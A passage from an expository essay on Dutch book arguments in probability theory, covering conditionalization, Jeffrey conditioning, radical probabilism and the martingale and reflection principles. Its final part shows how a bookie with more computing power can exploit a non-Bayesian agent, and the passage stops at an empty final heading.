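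Lewis's theorem also covers only evidence that had a positive probability beforehand. That excludes learning the exact value of a continuous quantity, which is routine in statistics and robotics. For example, a machine picks a number x at random between 0 and 1, and a coin then lands heads with probability x. Each exact value of x has probability zero, but the sensible plan is obviously to price heads at x dollars after seeing x. The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov's theory of conditional probability explains what is right about this plan. Over any range of readings, the planned prices must add up to the probability of getting both heads and a reading in that range. For readings above 0.5, this gives

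∫ x dx from 0.5 to 1 = 0.375,

which is indeed the probability of heads together with a reading above 0.5.

Rescorla's *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization* proves that only planning in this way avoids a sure loss in such cases, assuming the agent's probabilities are countably additive. His 2025 paper, *Non-Factive Kolmogorov Conditionalization*, extends the theorem and its converse to agents that may be mistaken about what they have learned.

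These theorems extend Lewis's argument to a much wider range of evidence, but they still concern only agents that follow an update rule. Rescorla lists kinds of learning that his treatment of Kolmogorov's theory leaves out, including experiences that make no statement certain, loss of memory, and the discovery of new concepts. In that paper he claims only a theorem about losses, which he distinguishes from an argument that agents ought to conditionalize.

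### Statisticians with a published rule

The statisticians David Freedman and R. A. Purves gave the idea a different form in "Bayes' Method for Bookies" (1969), whose title uses "bookie" for the person who posts the odds. Eaton and Freedman describe the setting in *Dutch book against some 'objective' priors* (2004). A model with an unknown parameter generates two results at random. The agent sees the first result and posts odds on the second, and the bookie then bets. The agent need not have posted any odds before seeing the first result, so there may be no earlier conditional price for the bookie to exploit.

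Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 1/4 or 3/4, and nobody knows which. The agent will see one toss and then price $1 tickets on the next. Its rule is to charge $0.50 for either side, whatever the first toss shows. The bookie buys a ticket on whichever side came up first. With either coin, the second toss matches the first with probability (3/4)² + (1/4)² = 0.625, so the bookie pays $0.50 for a ticket worth $0.625 and expects to gain $0.125, even though the agent's prices for heads and tails always add up to $1.

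The bookie must know the whole rule to be sure of this expected gain. If the first toss is heads, buying heads at $0.50 is a bad bet with the coin that favors tails. The bet makes sense only as part of a strategy that would have bought tails at $0.50 after tails, so the bookie must also know what the agent would have charged in that case.

The standard of winning is weaker than Lewis's, because the bookie needs only a positive expected gain for every possible value of the parameter. The bookie still loses $0.50 whenever the tosses differ, which happens 37.5% of the time. An agent that begins with a probability for each coin and conditionalizes is safe even by this standard, because the average of the bookie's expected gains over the coins, weighted by the agent's initial probabilities, is zero, so the gains cannot all be positive.

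Those initial probabilities must add up to 1. Statisticians sometimes apply Bayes' rule to "improper" priors, whose total is infinite, to try to assume as little as possible. Eaton and Freedman examine one that Harold Jeffreys (not Richard Jeffrey) recommended for several normally distributed quantities with unknown variances and correlations. An agent that has observed three such quantities ten times might bet on the next value of the first quantity, divided by the square root of the sum of its squared past values. The true standard deviation of this ratio is about 0.35, whatever the variances and correlations are. If the agent uses Jeffreys's prior, it will predict about 0.41 and so overprice tickets on extreme values, which the bookie can sell to it. The agent loses even though it follows the formula for conditionalization, because its odds don't come from initial probabilities that add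 up to 1.

### The step that needs the rule

Suppose the bookie knows the snow agent's prices tonight, but not its rule for updating them. After snow, the agent might price closure at $0.60 or at $1.00. The bookie has to decide tonight whether to sell or buy the refundable ticket, and each choice loses money in one of the two cases.

| Bookie's choice | Gain after snow if the morning price is $0.60 | Gain after snow if the morning price is $1.00 |
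|---|---|---|
| Sell at $0.80 tonight, buy back in the morning | +$0.20 | −$0.20 |
| Buy at $0.80 tonight, sell back in the morning | −$0.20 | +$0.20 |

The bookie can't solve the problem by waiting, because by morning the agent no longer offers the refundable ticket at $0.80. It also can't leave its position open, because its profit would then depend on whether the school closed. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the bookie has no strategy that guarantees a profit unless the agent has committed in advance to a particular departure from conditionalization. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that if the agent has a definite probability of following such a plan, the bookie can sometimes cover itself with a side bet that pays if the agent doesn't follow it. This side bet requires tickets on the agent's own future behavior.

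Jeffrey and Demski conclude that Lewis's argument applies only to agents that can foresee their updates. Demski calls the bookie's knowledge of the agent's update rule a major flaw in the argument, since a bookie can always take money from someone who knows less. That is too harsh when the agent also knows the rule, because the bookie then has no advantage in information and the agent could have found the conflict that the bookie exploits. But if only the bookie knows the rule, the case resembles the coin under the cup. Skyrms defended Lewis's theorem but also said that it does not show that an agent must have an update rule.

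Demski considers the objection that every change of belief has some mechanism behind it, that a theory of rational belief ought to supply a formula for it, and that any formula would make the agent's updates predictable, bringing the agent back within reach of Lewis's bookie. He answers that it matters whether the agent can predict the result, not whether a mechanism exists. He gives the example of someone who sees a convincing proof that P = NP. Whether P = NP is an open question in computer science, and most experts expect the answer to be no. The person might have no idea in advance what they would conclude, and would have to think it over. A bookie that could work out the result for itself would be more powerful than the one Lewis needed.

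### Jeffrey conditioning

Conditionalization also assumes that the agent becomes certain of something. Jeffrey's counterexample was a piece of cloth seen by candlelight. Suppose an agent thinks the cloth is equally likely to be red or brown, and that it is silk with probability 0.8 if red and 0.3 if brown. The agent's probability for silk is therefore 0.55. After looking at the cloth by candlelight, the agent becomes 80% confident that it is red, but hasn't learned anything about the cloth for certain.

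Jeffrey's rule, now called Jeffrey conditioning, covers such cases. If E₁, …, Eₙ are the possibilities the experience bears on, then

P_new(A) = P_old(A | E₁) × P_new(E₁) + … + P_old(A | Eₙ) × P_new(Eₙ).

For the cloth, the new probability of silk is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.70. If the agent had become certain of red, the formula would have given 0.8, so ordinary conditionalization is a special case. The experience changes the probabilities of the colors but not the probability of silk given each color. Demski calls such an update rigid.

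Skyrms notes that, under suitable assumptions, Jeffrey's rule has the same effect as ordinary conditionalization on the statement that the agent's probability for red is now 0.8. But this requires the agent to learn that statement for certain, whereas Jeffrey supposed that the agent learns nothing for certain.

Brad Armendt showed in 1980 that a bookie can make a Dutch book against an agent whose rule conflicts with Jeffrey's. Suppose the agent plans to lower its probability for silk given red from 0.8 to 0.6 after the look in poor light. Before the look, the bookie sells the agent a ticket on silk for $0.80, with a refund if the cloth is not red, and a $0.10 ticket that pays $0.20 if the cloth is red. After the look, the bookie buys back the silk ticket for $0.60, again with a refund if the cloth is not red. When someone sees the cloth in daylight, the agent has lost $0.10 whichever color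 it is. The bookie needed to know in advance that the agent's price for silk given red would fall to $0.60, but not how confident of red the agent would become.

In Skyrms's own argument for Jeffrey's rule, the agent sees a jellybean in dim light before someone announces its true color. He assumes that the dim look gives the agent information only about the color, so once the agent knows the color, the look should not affect its opinion of the flavor. Without that assumption, an agent might have good reason to change its conditional probabilities. If it had also touched the cloth, for example, it might reasonably revise its price for silk given red.

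Jeffrey did not strictly require conditional probabilities to stay fixed, and Demski calls updates that change them "fluid". If the agent might later price silk given red at either $0.60 or $1.00 and cannot foresee which, the bookie again cannot know whether to buy or sell the refundable ticket. Planning to keep the conditional probabilities fixed does not always protect the agent. If the agent knew beforehand that the look would raise its price for red from $0.50 to $0.80, a bookie could buy at the lower price and sell at the higher. To avoid that loss as well, the agent must set its present price equal to its present expectation of its later price, which is the martingale property.

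## The bookie who knows only the agent's present beliefs

Radical probabilists give the bookie less information than Lewis did. Their bookie knows every price the agent posts today, including prices for tickets on the agent's own later prices. It doesn't know which tickets will pay or what prices the agent will post tomorrow, and it must still profit in every case. Demski gave this rule only for agents that have no uncertainty about logic, because a future price might be computable from present beliefs, and then it is unclear what it means for the bookie not to know that price.

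In *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, the philosopher Anna Mahtani imagines a bookie with a spreadsheet of the agent's current probabilities. The bookie can refresh the spreadsheet at any time but can't look ahead, so it has to choose today's trades before it sees tomorrow's prices. A bookie who could see future prices would beat almost anyone. In Mahtani's example, an agent starts the morning with a probability of 1/2 that the cricket will be cancelled and raises it to 3/4 by lunchtime, perhaps because dark clouds gathered. A bookie who foresaw the rise could buy a ticket that pays £1 on cancellation from the agent for £0.50 in the morning and sell it back for £0.75 at lunch. The agent responded sensibly to the clouds, so its loss of £0.25 is no evidence that it is irrational.

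### A certificate for tomorrow's price

Suppose the agent prices a ticket on A at $0.50 today. It thinks its price tomorrow is equally likely to be $0.40 or $0.80, so the price it expects is 0.5 × $0.40 + 0.5 × $0.80 = $0.60. Demski's proof in *Radical Probabilism* uses a certificate that pays out tomorrow, in the amount of the agent's price for A at that time. The agent values this certificate at $0.60 today.

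The bookie buys the ticket from the agent for $0.50 and sells the agent the certificate for $0.60. Tomorrow the bookie sells the ticket back at the new price and uses the proceeds to pay out on the certificate.

| Bookie's trade | If tomorrow's price is $0.40 | If tomorrow's price is $0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the ticket today | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Sells the certificate today | +$0.60 | +$0.60 |
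| Sells the ticket back tomorrow | +$0.40 | +$0.80 |
| Pays the certificate tomorrow | −$0.40 | −$0.80 |
| Total | +$0.10 | +$0.10 |

The profit would still be $0.10 if tomorrow's price turned out to be $0.37, which the agent had thought impossible. If the agent expected a price of $0.40 tomorrow, the bookie would reverse every trade and again make $0.10. The agent is safe only if

P_today(A) = E_today[P_tomorrow(A)],

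where E_today stands for the agent's present expectation. This is the martingale property.

The bookie needs to know only the $0.60 figure, which the agent already believes today. It doesn't need to know how the agent will update. The ticket and the certificate will be worth the same tomorrow, and the bookie profits because the agent values them differently today. Demski also points out that the profit doesn't come from adopting tomorrow's opinion before the agent does.

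The non-Bayesian agent that thought a late flight 75% likely given fog, saw the fog and posted $0.60 can still satisfy the martingale property. If it had been sure on Monday that it would post $0.60 after fog, a bookie could have exploited the difference between $0.75 and $0.60. But perhaps it thought on Monday that, given fog, it was equally likely to post $0.90 or $0.60, depending on where its thinking led. Those prices average $0.75, so a bookie who knows only the agent's present beliefs has no sure profit, even though conditionalizing on the fog would have produced neither price.

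In Demski's view, almost any single change of belief is therefore permissible, except a rise from zero. If the agent's price for A is $0 today, its expected price tomorrow must also be $0. Prices can't be negative, so the agent must be certain today that tomorrow's price won't be positive.

### From tickets on prices to reflection

In his 2006 paper, Skyrms reaches the same property by adding assumptions one at a time. He starts with the requirement that today's prices lie in the cone of tomorrow's possible prices, which assumes nothing about how beliefs change. He then adds tickets on tomorrow's prices. An agent's price for such a ticket is a probability about a probability, and some philosophers have been suspicious of these. Skyrms thinks they may be less problematic than ordinary probabilities, because we may never find out whether A is true, but tomorrow everyone will know the price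 for A. The agent's prices for these tickets must therefore be additive in any case.

He next assumes, as the classical argument does, that everyone eventually learns the truth about everything and all the bets pay out. He also assumes that a guaranteed dollar later is worth a dollar now. Under these assumptions, the agent's prices for ordinary tickets must obey the laws of probability both today and tomorrow.

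A price ticket pays $1 if tomorrow's price for A is $0.80. A joint ticket pays $1 if tomorrow's price for A is $0.80 and A is true. If tomorrow's price is something else, both tickets become worthless. If it is $0.80, the price ticket is worth $1 and the joint ticket is worth $0.80, because the joint ticket then pays $1 if A is true and nothing otherwise. Either way, one joint ticket will be worth the same as 0.8 of a price ticket, so the agent must price them in that ratio today.

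If the agent posts $0.50 for the price ticket and $0.30 for the joint ticket, the bookie buys one joint ticket and sells 0.8 of a price ticket for $0.40, gaining $0.10. Tomorrow, either both tickets are worthless or the bookie sells the joint ticket for $0.80 and pays the $0.80 owed on the price ticket.

The ratio of the two prices is a conditional probability, so the result is

P_today(A | P_tomorrow(A) = a) = a

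for every a that the agent considers possible, in the sense of giving it a positive probability. Philosophers call this the reflection principle, after van Fraassen's work of 1984. Demski calls it strong self-trust, and explains that if you knew your own future belief, you would hold it already. He warns that it is slightly too strong, because logical induction gives reasons to weaken it in specific cases.

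The martingale property follows from reflection by averaging. Suppose an agent thinks it is equally likely to price A at $0.40 or $0.80 later, and would agree now with whichever price it learned it would set. Then it must price A at $0.60 now. The martingale property does not imply reflection, because an agent's disagreements with its possible later prices can cancel out on average.

In one sense, reflection makes every coherent agent a Bayesian. If the agent's price for A goes from $0.60 to $0.80, the new price is the one it would have reached by conditionalizing on "my price tomorrow will be $0.80". Skyrms accepts this, but notes that such a statement is very different from a report of an observation. The statement also doesn't help the agent choose a price, because the agent must settle on $0.80 before it can learn that the statement is true. Huttegger, in *The Probabilistic Foundations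 of Rational Learning* (2017), values reflection and the martingale property because they provide a test of whether learning is consistent even if no observational statement expresses what the agent has learned.

Skyrms has to assume more about the learning to derive a definite rule for changing beliefs. Suppose the agent will learn in two days whether B is true, and nothing else. It will then price a ticket on C at $0.90 if B is true and $0.20 if B is false. Tomorrow it will have an experience that bears only on B. If that experience leads it to price B at $0.50, it must price C at the midpoint, $0.55, which is the price Jeffrey conditioning gives. As with the jellybean, the argument fails if the experience also bears on other things. Skyrms adds that the argument for conditionalizing on B likewise requires the agent to learn only that B is true.

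### Why the agent must expect its beliefs to settle

Skyrms then imagines an endless succession of days, with Judgment Day after all of them. The bookie can run the certificate trade between any two days and make the bets conditional on the prices so far. So at every stage the agent must expect its later price to equal its current one, on average, which makes the sequence of prices a martingale. The prices are probabilities, so they stay between 0 and 1, and by the martingale convergence theorem a bounded martingale converges with probability one. Skyrms had written about convergence and martingales in the 1990s, in *Convergence in Radical Probabilism* and "The Structure of Radical Probabilism" (1996).

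A short calculation shows why the agent can't expect to keep changing its mind. Suppose we write down its opening price, p₀, and then write down a new price whenever it has moved at least $0.10 from the last one we recorded. We stop after some fixed number of days and record the closing price, pₙ. Whatever has happened so far, the agent expects the next change to be zero on average, so the products of different changes cancel in expectation. That leaves

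E[(p₁ − p₀)²] + E[(p₂ − p₁)²] + … = E[(pₙ − p₀)²] ≤ p₀(1 − p₀).

The inequality holds because no price can be below $0 or above $1. If the opening price is $0.50, the right-hand side is 0.25. Each move of at least $0.10 adds at least 0.01 to the sum, so the agent must expect at most 25 such moves on average, however many days we wait. For moves of at least $0.01, the limit is 2,500. A price that makes only finitely many moves of each size, however small, must converge.

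The calculation covers any finite number of days, and countable additivity extends it to infinitely many. If the average number of $0.10 moves is at most 25, the probability of more than 2,500 of them is at most 1%, whether we count over the first thousand days or the first million. But finite additivity alone doesn't guarantee that the probability is at most 1% over all the days together. An agent could think it very unlikely that the 2,501st move will have happened by any particular day, and still be certain that it will happen eventually. The agent in the infinite lottery similarly gave every number a probability of zero but was certain that some number would win.

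One way to rule out such an agent is to let the bookie make a countable infinity of bets. Coherence then requires countable additivity, the orthodox theorem applies, and in Skyrms's words, "Coherence entails convergence." *Beyond Finite Additivity* describes countable additivity as indispensable for theorems that hold "with probability one", but leaves open whether we should adopt it. De Finetti, however, excluded bookies who make infinitely many bets.

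Skyrms therefore also considers a bookie who can make only finitely many bets at a time but can return on later days. This bookie can enforce more than finite additivity. For example, someone might toss a fair coin and then pick a whole number, which the agent will learn tomorrow. If the coin lands heads, every number is equally likely. If it lands tails, 1 has probability 1/2, 2 has probability 1/4, and so on. Any particular number has probability zero after heads and a positive probability after tails, so conditionalizing on whichever number it learns will make the agent certain of tails. The agent prices heads at $0.50 today and knows that it will price heads at $0 tomorrow. The bookie can make a guaranteed $0.50 by selling it a ticket on heads today and taking the ticket back for nothing tomorrow, although no finite set of bets placed today could have guaranteed a profit.

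*Coherent Predictions are Strategic* (Lane and Sudderth, 1985) characterizes the agents that avoid a Dutch book in two-stage cases like this one. Such an agent's probabilities must be finitely additive, and its probability for anything must be the average of the probabilities it will have after the first result, weighted by how likely it thinks each result is. Mathematicians call such probabilities strategic. The averaging condition is the martingale property again, here applied to an agent that has announced its later odds.

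Roger Purves and William Sudderth had developed a theory of martingales for strategic probabilities in 1976. Skyrms credits Sandy Zabell's *It All Adds Up* (2002) with a version of the convergence result on this weaker basis. So a radical probabilist can agree with de Finetti about infinite sets of bets and still require an agent to expect its beliefs to converge. Researchers are still studying how much additivity such theorems need, and *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* (2026) rejects one proposed answer.

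On either version, the agent's confidence that its beliefs will converge comes from its own probabilities. It is certain today that its price for A will settle, but something may happen to which it gives probability zero. For example, if an agent is certain that a coin is biased but the coin is fair, its opinions can swing forever. The bookie can't turn those swings into a guaranteed profit under the present rule, because after buying a ticket at $0.40 it can't be sure that the price will ever return to $0.60. A bookie does trade on the swings in Demski's convergence proof, but that proof is for logical induction.

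Prices can also converge without reaching the truth. An agent that never learns anything relevant to A can keep its price at $0.50 forever, and these constant prices form a martingale that converges.

### Should the agent trust its later self?

An agent that expects to take a belief-distorting drug has no reason to defer to what it will believe afterwards, because its present beliefs are the sensible ones, as with Ulysses. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.01 to being able to fly and knows that a pill will raise this to 0.99 by tomorrow. The bookie can buy a ticket on "I can fly" from the agent for $0.01 today, sell it back for $0.99 tomorrow and make a certain profit of $0.98. To protect itself, the agent would have to become nearly certain that it can fly before taking the pill.

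The change can be smaller, and it need not be certain to happen. Mahtani describes Delia, who at the start of an evening is 70% confident that kebabs are healthy. She thinks there is a 20% chance that by 10 p.m. she will be drunk and irrationally 90% confident that they are. Learning that she was going to be 90% confident would not change her mind now, so she violates reflection. The bookie makes three trades with her.

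| Delia's trade | If her price at 10 p.m. is £0.90 | If it is anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Buys, for £0.04, a ticket that pays £0.20 if her 10 p.m. price is £0.90 | +£0.16 | −£0.04 |
| Sells a ticket on "kebabs are healthy" for £0.70, with a refund unless her 10 p.m. price is £0.90 | +£0.70 | £0.00 |
| Buys a ticket on "kebabs are healthy" for £0.90 at 10 p.m. | −£0.90 | no trade |
| Total | −£0.04 | −£0.04 |

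If the kebab tickets are in force, Delia has sold one and bought one, so it makes no difference whether kebabs are healthy. The simple certificate trade might not have worked against her. If she expects to post £0.65 whenever she doesn't post £0.90, her expected price is 0.2 × £0.90 + 0.8 × £0.65 = £0.70, the same as her present price.

Forgetting causes the same trouble. In an example that Mahtani adapts from the philosopher William Talbott, a man is certain that he is eating meatballs for dinner, but a year later he has forgotten and gives this a probability of 0.1. If he expects to forget, the bookie can sell him a ticket on the meatballs for $1 and pay him $0.10 for a certificate on the ticket's price next year. He could avoid losing $0.90 only by doubting, as he eats, that he is eating meatballs. Mahtani concludes that people who suspect they may forget something or misread evidence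 are not incoherent, a view she shares with Talbott, David Christensen and R. A. Briggs.

Demski replies that a radical probabilist has some idea of a "virtuous epistemic process", a way of thinking whose results it is prepared to accept. It expects to improve its beliefs by following that process, but it does not automatically trust whatever it believes next. A pill interrupts the process, so the agent needs a separate reason to trust the resulting beliefs. On Demski's account, an agent may also trust someone else's process, for instance because it considers that person better informed. But two rational agents may not trust each other at all, so replacing one agent's later beliefs with the other's may still count as a disruption.

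This is a sensible account of when an agent should defer to its later self, but it doesn't come from the Dutch book. The bookie is as sure to collect $0.98 from the agent that takes the pill as from one that plans to think carefully and foresees the same change. Demski accepts that the distinction is an interpretation of the axioms and does not follow from them. He also admits that people usually can't specify which changes in their own thinking would be improvements and which would be disruptions. He therefore limits the martingale property to changes the agent trusts, and he needs another argument to identify them.

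### Mahtani's test

Mahtani proposes to change what counts as a Dutch book. She starts from the logician's definition of consistency, under which a set of sentences is consistent if they are all true on some interpretation of their non-logical words. Someone who believes that all pencils are fish is deluded but consistent, because "pencil" could have meant cat and "fish" could have meant mammal. Someone who also believes that some pencil is not a fish is inconsistent, whatever the two words mean. By analogy, she counts an agent as incoherent only if it would accept a set of bets that loses money on every interpretation of the sentences the bets are about.

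In effect, the bookie still sees the spreadsheet of probabilities but understands only its logical words, such as "not" and "or". If an agent gives probability 0.6 to "all whales are mammals" and 0.5 to "not all whales are mammals", the bookie can sell it a £1 ticket on each for a total of £1.10 and pay out £1, without knowing what a whale is. The other Dutch books for the axioms of probability work the same way, so they pass the test.

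The book against Delia fails it. Her refundable ticket depends on the sentence "my credence at 10 p.m. is 0.9", but the trade at 10 p.m. depends on what her credence (degree of belief) actually is. Mahtani reinterprets "credence" as "half-credence". A half-credence of 0.9 would require an ordinary credence of 1.8, which is impossible, so the sentence is false even if Delia is 90% confident at 10 p.m. In that case, she loses £0.04 on the first ticket and has to refund the £0.70 she received for the second, but still buys the third. If kebabs are healthy, she makes £0.10 on the third ticket and ends up £0.06 ahead.

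The test also protects agents who are unsure of their own credences. Mahtani's Charlotte has a credence of 0.75 that London is a capital city, but is only 80% sure that this is her credence. A bookie who knows her credences can pay her £0.80 for a ticket that pays £1 if her credence is 0.75, and is certain to profit. Without some restriction on such bets, a bookie who knows only an agent's present beliefs could show that everyone who lacks perfect self-knowledge is irrational.

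But the test is a problem for radical probabilism, because the certificate trade fails it too. The certificate is equivalent to a set of tickets on sentences about tomorrow's price. On some interpretation, "tomorrow's price is $0.80" is true although the agent actually posts $0.40. The bookie then sells the ticket back for $0.40 but owes $0.80 on the certificate, and loses $0.30 overall. So an agent that prices A at $0.50 while expecting to price it at $0.60 tomorrow passes the test, even if it foresees no drink, drugs or forgetting and fully trusts its later judgment. Yet that agent does seem to be making a mistake. If we use Mahtani's test to clear Delia, we have to give up the Dutch-book argument for the martingale property altogether, and with it this route to convergence.

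Briggs had earlier tried to distinguish good Dutch books from bad ones by asking whether the bets would lose in every possible world, including worlds where the agent has different beliefs and would not accept the bets. Mahtani objects that, on the ordinary meaning of "possible world", this test would also defeat Lewis's argument for conditionalization. Briggs avoids that result by using the term in a technical sense, in which any evidence the agent gains is true in all the relevant worlds.

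Mahtani's own test leaves the status of conditionalization open. In Lewis's book, the same sentence, "it snowed", determines both whether the refundable ticket stays in force and whether the agent changes its price, so the bookie wins whatever the sentence means. But the bookie also needs the agent's update rule, which a spreadsheet of present probabilities doesn't contain. To make Lewis's argument work, Mahtani therefore has to add the agent's planned response to each piece of evidence, and she treats whether the bookie should have this information as a further question.

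## Why a bookie with more computing power can beat a non-Bayesian agent

A bookie who can't predict an agent's next opinion doesn't know which way to trade, and radical probabilism relies on this to protect agents that don't conditionalize. The reader who questioned Demski doubted that this protection would last. If the agent runs on a computer, its code and inputs determine every price it will post. A bookie with much more computing power could therefore work out which program the agent was running, perhaps with a logical inductor of its own, and then how to exploit it, without any inside information about the world.

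The bookie has to find the agent's program and then profit from it. Profiting is simpler, so we first assume that the bookie already has the code.

### Running the agent's code

Suppose the agent posts a price of $0.50 for an unproved mathematical statement A. It will keep thinking about A overnight without making any observations. It considers prices of $0.40 and $0.60 equally likely tomorrow, so its expected price is $0.50, the same as today's. The agent therefore has the martingale property, and the bookie can't profit from a certificate on tomorrow's price.

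But the overnight thinking is a calculation with only one possible result, and the program will in fact output 0.60. The bookie runs the program this evening, buys a ticket from the agent for $0.50 and sells it back tomorrow for $0.60. If the output had been 0.40, the bookie would have sold the ticket today and bought it back tomorrow. Either way it makes $0.10, and in general it makes

|P_tomorrow(A) − P_today(A)|

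on each ticket, without ever finding out whether A is true.

In Mahtani's cricket example, a bookie could have foreseen the agent's change of mind only by foreseeing the dark clouds. Here the bookie only has to do a calculation that the agent will do later. The agent's loss resembles its loss on the 87,653rd digit of pi, because tomorrow's price is also a logical fact that the agent hasn't worked out.

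The martingale property doesn't protect an agent from a bookie with more computing power, because it concerns the price the agent expects to post, which may differ from the price its program will output. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proves an approximate version for logical inductors. Take any sequence of statements, one for each day, that a program can generate in polynomial time. On day n, the inductor has a price for the nth statement and an expectation of the price it will post on some chosen later day, and the gap between the two shrinks to zero as n grows. An agent can meet this condition without knowing what tomorrow's calculation will show. The paper's algorithm is computable, so a bookie with a large enough machine could calculate its future prices too.

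The bookie may not need much more computing power than the agent. If the agent does twice as many steps of calculation each day as it did the day before, a bookie with twice its computing power can stay one day ahead. The agent could do the next day's calculation early and post the resulting price, but then a bookie who looked one day further ahead would profit. An agent is safe from this trade only if it never changes its prices through calculation alone. Such an agent would keep its price for a bet on a digit of pi at $0.10 until somebody told it the answer, so a bookie who had computed the digit would still profit.

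### Finding the program from its prices

Now suppose the bookie sees only the prices the agent has posted so far. It can list all possible programs, shortest first, and discard any that doesn't reproduce those prices. Some programs never stop running, and no procedure can identify all of them in advance, so the bookie can instead list pairs of a program and a time limit, and discard a pair if the program overruns. Garrabrant and colleagues use a similar method to list every polynomial-time trader, but treat a program that overruns as making no trades.

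Each day the bookie trades on the prediction of the first pair still on its list. Suppose the agent has posted prices of $0.50, $0.60, $0.50 and $0.60. A program that alternates between these two prices fits the history, so the bookie sells a ticket for $0.60 and expects to buy it back for $0.50. But a program that alternates for four days and then posts $0.90 fits just as well. If the agent is running that second program, the bookie loses $0.30 and removes the alternating program from its list.

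Suppose the agent's own program, paired with a sufficient time limit, is kth on the list. The bookie then makes at most k − 1 wrong predictions, because each one eliminates at least one earlier pair. If it trades one ticket at a time, it can lose up to $1 on each wrong prediction. The number k can be enormous, since there are more than 10^30 programs of up to 100 bits.

A bookie with more computing power can reduce these losses. Suppose it knows that the agent's program is at most 100 bits long and how long the program runs each day. It can then run every such program it has not yet ruled out, buy if more of them predict a rise than a fall, and sell otherwise. Each losing trade rules out at least half of the remaining programs, so the bookie makes at most 100 losing trades. At first, however, it must run more than 10^30 programs a day.

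The bookie may not recover its early losses even after it finds the program. If the agent's price for A has settled by then, the bookie can't win anything more on A. It needs a supply of other statements on which the agent will still change its mind, such as one about a new digit of pi each day.

The bookie also can never be certain that it has found the right program, because any finite price history also fits programs that will later give different prices. It therefore doesn't have a Dutch book in the classical sense. At best it meets the weaker standard of limited possible losses and unlimited possible gains.

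Even that takes some care, because the bookie doesn't know k, so it can't tell beforehand how much it might lose. It can limit its total loss to $1 by setting aside $0.50 for trades based on the first candidate, $0.25 for trades based on the second, and so on, and keeping each candidate's trades small enough that they can't lose more than that candidate's share. Garrabrant and colleagues combine their traders in much the same way, with a budget for each and smaller weights for those further down the list. Trades based on the right candidate never lose money, so its share grows without limit if the agent's prices keep moving enough. But if that candidate is 100th on the list, its share starts at less than a billionth of a billionth of a billionth of a dollar.

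### Would conditionalizing help?

So far the agent has made no new observations, and its code alone has determined its prices. More computing power can't supply an input that the bookie hasn't seen, such as the result of a coin toss.

The coin from the earlier example lands heads with probability either 1/4 or 3/4. A Bayesian agent considers the two equally likely, so it posts $0.50 for a ticket on "the coin favors heads". After one toss it will conditionalize, and its price will be $0.75 after heads or $0.25 after tails. A bookie who has read the agent's code knows both prices but not how the coin will land. If the bookie buys a ticket today, it could gain or lose $0.25 tomorrow. Skyrms's converse theorem rules out any combination of bets that would guarantee a profit.

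Suppose a non-Bayesian agent has the same prices today but overreacts to the toss, and will post $0.90 after heads or $0.10 after tails. These prices also average $0.50, so the agent has the martingale property. But its code contains its update rule, so a bookie who has the code can use Lewis's argument. Today the bookie buys a ticket from the agent on "the coin favors heads" for $0.75, refundable if the toss is tails, and sells the agent a ticket on the same statement for $0.25, refundable if the toss is heads. After the toss, the bookie closes whichever trade is still in force.

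| Toss | Price today, given that toss | Agent's price after the toss | Bookie's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | $0.75 (bookie buys) | $0.90 (bookie sells) | $0.15 |
| Tails | $0.25 (bookie sells) | $0.10 (bookie buys) | $0.15 |

When the observations are unpredictable, knowing the code lets the bookie exploit the non-Bayesian agent but not the Bayesian one.

The non-Bayesian agent could still be safe if its reaction depended on a second event that the bookie couldn't foresee. For example, it might toss a fair coin of its own to choose between posting $0.90 and $0.60 if the first toss landed heads, for an average of $0.75, and between $0.40 and $0.10 if it landed tails, for an average of $0.25. The bookie would again lack an input that no amount of computing could supply. If the agent's reaction depended on further thought instead, the bookie could run the agent's code for each possible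 result of the first toss and find out what it would post.

Unpredictable outcomes can sometimes protect even an agent with foolish prices. *Computable randomness is about more than probabilities* (2020) considers a forecaster who posts odds on a series of events and a sceptic who bets against them. For every forecasting system, there is at least one sequence of outcomes on which no computable betting strategy makes a sceptic who can't borrow rich without limit. For example, an agent might price heads at $0.90 on every toss for no good reason. If the coin happens to have a 90% chance of landing heads on each toss, a computable bookie will almost certainly have no way to get rich, but the agent can't rely on getting such a coin.

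Conditionalizing does not protect a Bayesian agent from a bookie that can compute the observations in advance. Suppose a machine reports "heads" or "tails" according to the successive binary digits of pi, and the agent believes these are tosses of the coin. A bookie that has computed the next digit and knows the machine will report heads buys a ticket on "the coin favors heads" for $0.50, then sells it back for $0.75 after the report. The agent loses money even though it updates exactly as Bayes' rule requires, because the bookie knew what the report would be.

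This agent is not coherent in the classical sense, which requires certainty about every digit of pi. However, no program can be logically omniscient about a theory rich enough to describe computer programs. A Bayesian agent that runs on a computer can conditionalize perfectly on what it observes, but it will still be wrong or unsure about some logical facts, and a bookie with more computing power may know them.

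### A sentence with no right price

The agent that posted $0.10 for a digit of pi could at least have computed the digit and posted the right price. Garrabrant and colleagues discuss a kind of sentence for which no right price exists. For each day n, there is a sentence that amounts to

"The agent's price for this sentence on day n is below $0.50."

Logicians can construct such a sentence in any theory that can describe computer programs by using Gödel's diagonal lemma, which lets a sentence refer to itself. The bookie needs the agent's code to write the sentence but doesn't have to run the code.

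On day n the bookie computes the agent's price p for the sentence, or simply reads it if the agent has already posted it.

| Agent's price p | The sentence is | Bookie's trade | Bookie's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $0.50 | True | Buys a ticket for p | $1 − p, which is more than $0.50 |
| $0.50 or more | False | Sells a ticket for p | p, which is at least $0.50 |

The threshold of one half gives the bookie the largest guaranteed gain. If the sentence said "below $0.80" instead, an agent that posted $0.79 would lose only $0.21.

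Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the agent's problem with a friend who owns a high-precision brain scanner. The friend asks how likely you think it is that, at 10 a.m. tomorrow, you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. If you become confident that the claim is true, your probability rises above 80% and makes it false, but if you become confident that it is false, your probability drops and makes it true. Your best response is to stay so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will show a probability above or below it. But your friend can see the reading once the scanner has taken it, and could then bet against you.

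### From one bet to unlimited profit

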